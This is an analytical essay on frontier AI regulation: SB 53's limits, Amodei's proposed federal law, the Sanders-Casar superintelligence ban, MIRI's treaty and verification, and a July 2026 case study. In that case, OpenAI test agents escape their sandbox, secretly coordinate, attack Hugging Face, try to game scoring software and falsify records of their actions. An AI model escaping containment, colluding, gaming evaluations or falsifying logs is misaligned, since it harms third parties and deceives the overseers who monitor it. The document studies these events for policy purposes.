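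Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, which American law regulates largely as institutions, and contrast them with drug makers, whose products need approval one by one. What a drug maker does after selling a pill doesn't usually make that pill more dangerous, but a bank's failure can suddenly make a safe product risky. A frontier developer is more like the bank because it keeps running, updating and guarding its models after release. The comparison works less well for open-weight models, which leave the developer's control much as a pill leaves the factory.

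For example, they suggest covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. Legislators can follow a company's spending more easily than the details of its training methods, and the list of big spenders changes slowly. The state laws already partly take this approach, because most of their duties depend on revenue as well as compute. The federal framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 does too. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would cover developers that train models using more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

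At least at first, a spending rule would miss a small company that finds a cheap way to build something dangerous, and Ball and Ramakrishnan leave some role for rules about models. They take no position on how demanding the duties should be, so their argument is more about whom a regulator should watch than what it should require.

### The ladder of sanctions

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, gives the best-known account of how a regulator should respond to a breach. It ranks the possible responses by severity: persuasion, a warning letter, a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, suspension of the company's licence and loss of the licence. The regulator normally starts with persuasion, moves to harsher measures if the company resists and returns to milder ones when it cooperates. Punishing a company that would have fixed the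 problem anyway teaches it to hide the next one, but a dishonest company will keep breaking the rules if the regulator never goes beyond persuasion.

The lower steps depend on the top one. Suppose a company saves $50 million by launching a model without the safety tests it has promised. A $1 million fine won't deter it, even if the regulator is certain to catch it. But suppose the regulator can also suspend the model, which earns $20 million a day. A 5 per cent chance of a 60-day suspension costs the company $60 million on average, so it does better to run the tests. A polite letter may then be enough, and the regulator may never have to suspend anything.

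A severe sanction on its own doesn't work either, because nobody will believe that a regulator would close a company over a late report, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted the steps in between. They also proposed enforced self-regulation, an arrangement close to California's SB 53. Each company writes its own rules, the regulator approves them or sends them back, and the company faces punishment for breaking them. SB 53 includes the first and last parts but not the regulator's approval.

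The American state laws have no approval step and no severe final sanction. The heaviest penalty any of them provides for a breach is a fine of a few million dollars. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. The threat to block a model would be most credible before its release. Once hospitals, banks and hundreds of millions of people rely on a model, a regulator will hesitate to switch it off, much as governments hesitate to let a very large bank fail.

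How hard the power is to use also matters. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential draft bill from Anthropic that Politico obtained. The bill would have allowed the government to block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. An official would have to make that case before any harm had occurred, against a company that knew the model far better. Companies might reasonably expect that, with so high a threshold, the government would never block a model.

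### Amodei's proposed federal law

Anthropic's chief executive has since asked for something stronger. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, outlined a law for frontier companies with five central elements. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a column hostile to the plan, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarise them in much the same way:

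1. Risk assessment. A company would assess the risks before it trained a new frontier model or used one internally, as well as before release. It would disclose serious incidents publicly and share sensitive material with evaluators or regulators.
2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. They would also try to break through the company's protection of its weights and algorithms. If the risk was unacceptable, the government could block a release, a training run or internal use, following a defined administrative process.
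3. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier company would have outside evaluators working inside it with access like an employee's, an arrangement modelled on bank supervision. They could come from the government or from licensed private organisations.
4. A speed limit on self-improvement. For "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve its future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the wait, and there would probably be narrow exceptions for safety work.
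5. Pacing. An agency would set capability thresholds and the safety and security measures that go with them. It would block the training or deployment of any model that was too capable for the measures in place, even if the model posed no imminent danger.

The first three would fill most of the gaps in California's version of trust but verify. Outsiders would see a model before release and gather evidence themselves, and the government could stop the company if the evidence was bad. The speed limit and the pacing rule go further because they restrict development itself. The speed limit should keep people involved to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor alone.

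Both rules would leave an agency with difficult judgments. A company could argue that its new model was only slightly more capable than the last one, in which case no waiting period would apply. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a cap on compute, but the essay gives no values for them. Someone would have to set them, and SB 53 leaves that same decision to the companies.

Amodei also wants federal law to be mainly a floor that states can exceed, rather than a ceiling that preempts stricter state laws. Illinois, for example, could then keep its annual audit even if Congress required none. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) gives a practical reason to worry about ceilings. California's legislature can amend a law fairly quickly, but Congress can take years even when there is general agreement that a law needs changing.

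Industry groups would prefer one national standard. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, said at a December 2026 panel that conflicting state rules burden smaller businesses most. His argument is stronger for consumer rules, such as age checks, than for frontier laws, which cover a handful of large companies and are so far nearly identical in the three states that have them.

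The main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. But Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that one of the bill's two sponsors, Lori Trahan, called in November for a version that lets more protective state laws stand. Under that version, someone would have to decide which state laws are more protective.

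Anthropic's record on this point is mixed. Its confidential draft would have displaced so much state law that Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI on the Substack thezvi, said in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that he didn't think it was clearly better than passing nothing. He strongly agreed with the position the essay took later. Either the company changed its mind, or it is willing to trade away this preference in negotiations.

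Amodei holds that complying with an AI law should not protect a company from being sued, as Shavell argued about regulation in general. But Amodei would hold companies liable only when they "fail to exercise reasonable care". This is ordinary negligence rather than the strict liability Weil proposed, so the problem Edelman found in discrimination cases could recur if companies use a clean audit as evidence of care.

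### Vague frameworks and reports written to pass

A company can weaken much of this scheme by wording its commitments vaguely, because it is hard to show that a promise to do "appropriate" testing has been broken. The usual reply is that the law should set minimum contents for each company's framework and require an outside audit. ARI suggests basing standards, including minimum safety measures, on the best of the industry's own commitments, and giving an agency the power to change what a framework must contain.

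A minimum standard might require every developer to test a model with its safeguards removed before staff start using it, and to state in advance which result would stop the release. A company could still do both badly, but it couldn't skip them, and the auditor would have something specific to check.

Mowshowitz supports compulsory risk reports and independent audits of them, but doubts that anyone can specify a report that an unwilling company couldn't game. The reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google now publish often contain alarming or embarrassing findings. Mowshowitz thinks this is because the people involved follow the spirit of the exercise. He sees no wording that would make xAI or Meta equally candid if they decided to resist, or keep the other three candid if they stopped cooperating.

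Anthropic wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework" to satisfy SB 53 and kept its older safety policy alongside it. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate whose criticisms Mowshowitz reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls the compliance version weaker and says it contains nothing binding on internal deployment. If he is right, a company with a better reputation for safety than most responded to an enforceable duty by promising less in the document the state can enforce. Making promises binding can therefore lead companies to promise less, which is probably the best reason not to rely on publication alone.

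The objection seems right about reports and any other requirement that a company can meet by describing itself, but it is weaker against evidence that someone else collects. A company can choose every word of its risk report, but it has less influence over what a licensed tester finds or what an embedded evaluator reads in its internal messages. Mowshowitz says that companies have not yet given evaluators the full access of an employee. He also says that when a company ignores the spirit of a report, the most anyone can do is notice. A regulator with escalating sanctions could do more, such as sending in inspectors when a report is thin.

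### A common floor for competitors

Companies often say they would be more careful if their rivals were too. Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to spend three extra months on safety before a launch. The table shows what the first company gains or loses, in millions of dollars, compared with both rushing. The figures are invented and include the value the company puts on a lower chance of disaster.

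| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | +150 | −400 |
| Company rushes | +600 | 0 |

Rushing pays better whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both rush and end up with nothing, although each would be $150 million better off if they both waited. A law can change this by making both wait, so that neither loses anything to the other by being careful. But for the law to work here, a company that rushes has to expect a penalty of more than $450 million, the difference between $600 million and $150 million. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and a rule with a fine that small would do little to stop the race, even if it applied to both companies.

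Anthropic's conduct fits this account fairly well. It postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei recommends that everyone wait at least four times as long. A company that would accept a longer delay only if its rivals did too would behave like this, but a company that wanted credit for caution without much delay might do the same.

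The companies might agree to a delay, but competition law can forbid rivals from coordinating how fast they release products. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. A delay required by statute would avoid that problem.

Amodei's argument for compulsory rules depends less on competition. He argues that a single company that abandons its commitments could endanger the public, however careful the others are. Diario TI reports that he therefore wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine. On this argument, a minimum standard is worth having even if it changes nothing at the most careful companies, because the danger comes mainly from the least careful one.

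Both arguments weaken when a serious competitor is outside the law. Hot Air objects that Amodei's law would bind only American developers, while Chinese companies released the weights of new flagship models nearly every month in 2026. In the table, a rival that faces no penalty will rush. The American company, which the law requires to be careful, then loses $400 million, a worse result for it than having no law. The public would still get whatever safety comes from having one careful company instead of none, but it would be exposed to the risks the rival creates by rushing.

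Amodei proposes keeping foreign rivals far enough behind that American companies can slow down without being overtaken. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) lists the measures: blocking sales to China of chips and chipmaking equipment, cutting off remote access to data centres, protecting weights and algorithms from theft, and acting against distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. If American companies were nine months ahead, for example, safety work could delay them by up to nine months before a rival drew level. But the delays add up from one model to the next, so the lead would have to keep growing to offset them.

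A country can also apply its rules to anyone who sells there, as the EU does. If the United States did this, foreign developers would have to comply to sell to American customers. Such rules would have much less effect on open-weight models, because a developer can post the weights abroad and people in America can download them without buying anything.

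## The view that only limits on development would reduce the risk

Some of the people most worried about AI think the main danger is superintelligence, usually defined as AI that is substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. They think better audits and larger fines would not deal with this danger. They argue that nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely, so governments should keep companies from building it until somebody does.

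### Why a safety rule might have nothing to require

The best-known version of this view comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence made with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. Four of their colleagues, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, then drafted a treaty to prevent it. The case for limits goes roughly like this:

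1. Nobody knows how to make AI that is far more capable than people reliably safe.
2. A rule can require a precaution only if somebody knows what the precaution is.
3. So a rule that lets development continue can make companies describe the danger, but can't make them remove it.
4. The way to lower the risk is therefore to stop development short of such systems until somebody has solved the problem.

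A health department can require cold fridges because microbiologists learned that cold slows the growth of bacteria. If nobody knew why chicken made people ill, the department could still require a temperature log, a manual and a food-safety officer, but customers would keep falling ill even if cooks met every requirement honestly.

Scher and colleagues give several reasons for thinking that AI safety is in this state. A model's behaviour depends on billions or trillions of weights set by training, and nobody can adjust them by hand to give the model a particular goal. Companies have also failed at easier problems. Users can still get round a model's safeguards with carefully worded requests, and models sometimes lie or cheat at tasks despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. Companies can work on these faults by trial and error because everyone survives the errors, but the first serious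 error with a superintelligence might leave nobody able to correct it.

People who favour limits on development can accept everything the sceptics say about paperwork and still conclude that the law could reduce the danger by prohibiting the dangerous activity. Meyer and Rowan expected compliance to be ceremonial wherever outsiders can't judge results, and safety from superintelligence may be the hardest result of all to judge. The sceptics would rely on lawsuits and resilience, but neither helps with extinction, because no one would be left to sue or recover. A company would find a prohibition harder to satisfy on paper, provided inspectors can see whether the activity is going on.

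People can support limits on development without being sure of disaster. Scher and colleagues think even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable, which seems reasonable, since that is about 800 million deaths on average. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome at 10 per cent or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. These are opinions rather than measurements, but they show that the worry extends well beyond MIRI.

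A government that can't tell a company how to make a model safe might still recognise an unsafe one and block it, as the agency in Amodei's proposed federal law would. Ignorance about how to make models safe is therefore a weaker reason for prohibition than it seems. Blocking unsafe models would lower the risk if tests could reveal the danger in time. Ordinary safety rules can also reduce other risks, such as the theft of a model that helps with biological weapons. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive disasters of that kind, so they argue that such rules miss the largest danger, not that they are useless.

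### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, the bill defines superintelligence as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity. Three weeks earlier, Sanders and Casar's summary in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* had covered systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of domains or tasks, which arguably described models already on sale.

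A ban that applied only to finished superintelligence would come too late. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, an essay by a lawyer, makes this point about proposals to prohibit any AI that could cause human extinction. If only the extinction shows that a system was prohibited, nobody will be left to enforce the law. The essay recommends clear thresholds and bans on concrete precursors, as in nuclear treaties.

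The bill lists six "superintelligence precursor characteristics" and would make it illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays any one of them, even inside the company that made it. One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions others, including helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions.

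The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that employees at leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats made large gains in the November elections, but President Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence".

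The sponsors' case rests partly on what AI companies have promised. A release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, notes that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each said they would halt or delay development if their models outran their safeguards. The sponsors say none of them has taken meaningful steps to back this up. In the same release, Casar called cutting-edge AI "less regulated than the average food truck", which an inspector can close.

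Critics object that the list of precursors describes products people already use. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) cites the sponsors' own press release, which says today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI, both of which the bill lists. Lawyers could argue about whether a model "greatly" accelerates research. METR, for instance, estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI's help with research. But a model that automates research would be illegal regardless of how much it speeds up the work. The bill also never defines "recursive self-improvement", although Casar presented stopping it as a central aim.

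Reason's reading of the bill's text seems right. "Deceiving humans" could describe nearly any chatbot, and because the ban covers possession, it might reach a business that merely runs a downloaded copy of a model. The sponsors could answer that a pause is meant to cover today's most capable models and that the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, but Casar also said the bill would not pause all AI. If the ban made so many products illegal on its first day, prosecutors would have to pick a few offenders and ignore the rest, which would make the ban performative too.

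MIRI's treaty sets limits on training compute, which an inspector can apply more consistently than a word like "deceive". It would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The limit is severe enough to prohibit a repeat of the run of about 4 × 10^24 operations that trained DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025.

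### Bans, pauses and pacing

Sanders and Casar combine a ban on superintelligence, which would last until Congress repealed it, with a pause on advanced AI, which would end once the new department had its rules and reviews in place. If nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, that justifies stopping until somebody does, but doesn't by itself justify stopping for ever. The new department's scientists wouldn't know either, which is a problem for the pause. They could prolong it or end it with rules that mainly produce documents.

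MIRI's treaty sets a more demanding condition for ending a pause. The halt would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a milder proposal in November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, companies would agree not to cross common limits, based partly on how well a model predicts text, until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a "concrete milestone". Pachocki didn't say what the first limit should be.

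Under agreed pacing, development continues but more slowly. Amodei (2026) made the best-known proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. Amodei dismisses the 2023 calls for a pause, arguing that researchers could have done little with the time because studying the dangers of advanced AI in the models of that period would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Amodei now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because current models are capable enough to teach researchers a great deal.

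Amodei gives two reasons for the change of mind. The first is that progress had sped up sharply since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second is that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. That attack did little economic damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

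The plan has three stages, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company takes in the kind of resident outsiders that Amodei's proposed law would later require. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished models.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
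3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones as far as possible, taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Anthropic committed to the embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same that day. Evaluators would let a company's rivals check that it was keeping a promise to slow down, but the slowing itself depends on the agreements between companies and between governments.

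Eight days earlier, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, the legislators who wrote their states' frontier AI laws, had asked the companies to negotiate a pact among themselves. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes their proposal, the Mutually Agreed Pacing framework, which third parties would verify. The legislators didn't see it as a replacement for legislation, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, and none of their laws gives a state the power to slow development. A pact would still need an agreed measure of how fast is too fast, and some consequence for a company that broke it.

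Senator Sanders thinks pacing is too weak. "You don't just ease up on the gas pedal" when racing towards a cliff, he said in a release that the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Amodei would reject the comparison, because AI development doesn't have to stop if it can be steered.

### Whether careful work can make the risk small

In the November essay, Amodei argues that the chance of an AI disaster depends on how carefully a company trains a model, how well it can look inside the model, and whether it holds the model back when something seems wrong. He objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He thinks people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices.

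Mowshowitz agrees on his blog, thezvi, that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he finds no explanation of why Amodei expects this to be true of much stronger systems, or why Anthropic would realise in time if it weren't.

Much of the disagreement is about whether lessons from weaker models carry over to stronger ones. Suppose a company finds that a model cheats on its tests, changes the training, and sees that the next three models don't cheat. If the repair keeps working as the models improve, an extra year of such work is valuable. But if a later model can cheat without being detected, the company will see the same clean results and wrongly conclude that the repair still works. Nobody can settle this by experiment without building the stronger model. Faults persist in current models, so companies haven't solved the problem yet. That is some evidence that the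 problem is hard, but not that it is unsolvable.

Waiting also has drawbacks. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank in Washington, opposes the Sanders and Casar bill because more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower prices. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up some of these benefits, hurt industry and financial markets, surrender America's lead and risk exposing sensitive information to inspectors. They think these losses and risks are worth accepting to avoid a 10 per cent chance of extinction. Someone who put the chance at one in a million could reasonably reject the treaty.

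### If one country stops and others continue

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Scher and colleagues largely agree about a pause in one country. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries stopped together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

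They therefore want the agreement to cover every country. The United States and China would lead it, attract other states with security and access to AI infrastructure, and impose sanctions on those that refused. Because the treaty would bind China too, it answers the objection that a pause would hand China the lead. On thezvi, Mowshowitz asks Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties. He suspects Amodei's answer is no. Amodei's argument against a pause would then have to rest on AI's benefits and on confidence that companies can build it safely.

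The objection that a pause is infeasible is harder to answer, because China might refuse to freeze development while it is behind. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* suggests offering China equal access to the world's supply of computer chips if it agrees to ban recursive self-improvement. The United States would have to accept approximate parity with China, which could use the chips to catch up. That conflicts with Amodei's plan to preserve an American lead.

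### What an agreement would have to verify

Each government would suspect the other of continuing in secret, so inspectors would have to check where the advanced chips are, what their owners use them for, and whether researchers are finding ways to get more from fewer chips. MIRI's treaty would ban clusters of more than 16 Nvidia H100 processors, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

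Research is much harder to monitor. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, or around 10^21 operations. MIRI's treaty would leave a cluster of that size unmonitored and would require no approval for a training run that small. So even if inspectors accounted for every large cluster, a good deal of useful research could continue undetected. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips to test its ideas, which would make it easier to detect.

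Scher lists 28 ways to catch or deter violations. Many have precedents:

- Whistleblowers could receive rewards, as they do from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.
- Auditors could work full time inside AI companies, as federal inspectors have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.
- Inspectors could demand entry to a suspicious site at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members this right, but none has ever used it.
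- AI systems could read a company's code and report banned research without revealing trade secrets to the inspectors.

Some of the other methods could become paperwork themselves, such as having several employees periodically state that their company is doing no banned research. Scher gives these methods a lower priority than code review and resident auditors.

Much of the law's effect might come from deterring people. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would reduce worldwide effort on frontier AI research to 1–10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If progress fell in proportion, advances that previously took a year would take 10 to 100 years.

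That estimate becomes less reliable as AI takes over the research. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills today, few enough that inspectors could interview the most important ones. An AI system that does research is easy to copy and much easier to hide than a person, especially if it runs on an ordinary computer. Inspectors could monitor AI systems more closely than would be acceptable with people, but they would have to find them first. Scher and colleagues believed in November 2025 that their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but warned that later advances could weaken it. Ten months later, Amodei described AI that had begun to speed up its own development.

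## How the law handled the 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California's SB 53 had been in effect for six months, and the frontier AI laws of New York and Illinois had not yet taken effect. The break-in was therefore the first serious test of an American frontier AI law. State officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report it.

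### What happened

From 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to measure how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI gave them hacking tasks in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to have no internet access. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity in its public products.

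OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. But Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for METR, that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to communicate. By 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A fault in the test had given many of them impossible tasks, and they began to look together for ways to fool the scoring software. On 11 July this search grew into an attack on Hugging Face involving about 700 agents. OpenAI first said the aim was to get secret information to cheat with, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mostly trying to find out how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

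The public learned of this from the two companies. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own. It then invited the METR investigators, who spent six days at its offices and published their findings on 26 August.

OpenAI decided what the investigators could look into. They could examine events from 26 June to 13 July, although Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that the company had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had investigated the incident or what it planned to fix. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but the investigators state that they disclosed any removal that mattered to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that they worried a harsh report might discourage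 companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their wording.

### Why California's law did not apply

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Under SB 53, a developer has to report an event only if it fits at least one of the four kinds of critical safety incident listed in the law.

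| Reportable incident under SB 53 | How the break-in compares |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury | Nobody reported an injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass | The law's list of dangerous conduct includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but the harm must be on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
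| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | Loss of control describes the event well, but again there was no reported injury |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

Only the deception clause could plausibly apply, and only if all of its conditions are met. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide anything. METR's investigators later found that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated contained some falsification, all of it small-scale. The agents were trying to mislead the scoring software, which they wrongly believed would read those records. Lawyers could argue either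 way about whether that counts as deceiving the developer to get around its monitoring.

The exception for tests probably doesn't help OpenAI, because the company designed its evaluation to elicit hacking skill on set tasks, not falsified records or an attack on a real business.

The requirement of "materially increased catastrophic risk" is harder to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that nearly every improvement in a model's abilities increases the possible consequences of its actions, and that this incident caused limited financial damage and was far from a mass disaster. But hundreds of agents had coordinated an attack that no human ordered, and Amodei thought this alarming enough to help justify slowing the whole industry. The Office's conclusion is defensible, but no court has tested it, and Snow announced it 16 days before METR published the evidence of falsified records.

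A more basic problem with the definition is that a company must work out whether its model deceived it, or whether the risk has increased, before it knows whether it has to report anything. That may take a long investigation. Requiring injury creates a different problem, because the company doesn't have to report until someone has been hurt, and by then regulators would probably have heard about the incident anyway.

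### What a report would have added

If SB 53 had covered the break-in, the state would have learned very little from the required report. The report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. OpenAI's public announcement on 21 July was more informative, and it came before the report would have been due. Even if the company had discovered the attack on 11 July, the day it began, it would have had 15 days, until 26 July, to report it.

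A wider reporting duty might have mattered more before July. OpenAI had seen irregular activity in May, and Reuters later linked its agents to the hijacking of a German website that month, which the company had not disclosed. If the law had required OpenAI to report such events, officials could have asked, before the agents reached Hugging Face, how it was isolating its tests. Reporting would have helped only if the Office had understood the warning and acted on it, and SB 53 gives the Office no power to order a company to change a test.

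Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report loss of control and the theft of a model even when nobody is hurt. More generally, they would base the duty to report on whether an event reveals something new, such as an unexpected dangerous ability or a security failure. To limit the burden, a company could send a brief notice at first and the details after it had dealt with the emergency. This would also address the objection, raised by some of the trade groups that opposed SB 53 in 2025, that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days (California Legislature, *Senate Third Reading SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025).

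A broader duty would produce more reports, many of them about minor faults. A spokesperson for the Office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". It is reasonable not to require a report for every phishing email, but that is a weak reason to leave out an attack on another business by a company's own agents.

### How the gap got into the law

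Legislators created at least part of the gap deliberately. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) traces it to amendments made on 5 September 2025, a week before the legislature's final votes. The July draft had required companies to report the theft or unauthorised alteration of a model's weights if it could create a safety risk. The amended version required a report only if someone was injured or killed. A spokesman for Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener said soon afterwards he couldn't recall many of the details.

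New York's legislature had passed a broader definition that covered events giving "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The San Francisco Public Press reported that these could include a model acting without a user's request. The break-in would have been much more likely to qualify under that definition. But New York later adopted California's definition, as did Illinois, so neither state's law will close the gap when it takes effect in January 2027.

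Wiener now says that the veto of his first bill, SB 1047, was a mistake. "I believe this incident would have been covered by SB 1047," he told Mission Local, arguing that the bill gave the state several ways to act. Its yearly outside audits might have found weaknesses in OpenAI's testing, but its kill switch would have helped only after somebody at the company noticed the problem and decided to use it. Wiener was running for Congress at the time and had an interest in claiming he had been right. Still, the break-in weakened opponents' objection that the risks SB 1047 addressed were hypothetical.

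The governor's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs." The law provides for a yearly review by the Department of Technology, but the text in AGORA limits that review to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Nothing in the law requires anyone to revisit the definition of a critical safety incident.

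### Why the EU heard about it

OpenAI reported the break-in to the European AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the EU's AI Act made this incident reportable but may not cover similar ones in future.

The uncertainty comes from a mismatch inside the Act. Article 55 requires companies that make the largest general-purpose *models* to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. But the Act's definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes in its guide to the reporting rules, refers to an incident or malfunction of an AI *system*. A model is the trained component, and a system is something built with it, such as a chatbot or an agent that can use a computer. The incident must also lead, directly or indirectly,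 to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

OpenAI had connected its models to tools and set them to work, so the agents were arguably systems. But a thief could copy a model's weights from a server without any system malfunctioning. Even the break-in doesn't fit the four results well. It killed nobody and didn't bring down a power grid, so the argument for reporting it under the Act alone would probably depend on harm to property or a breach of rights such as data protection.

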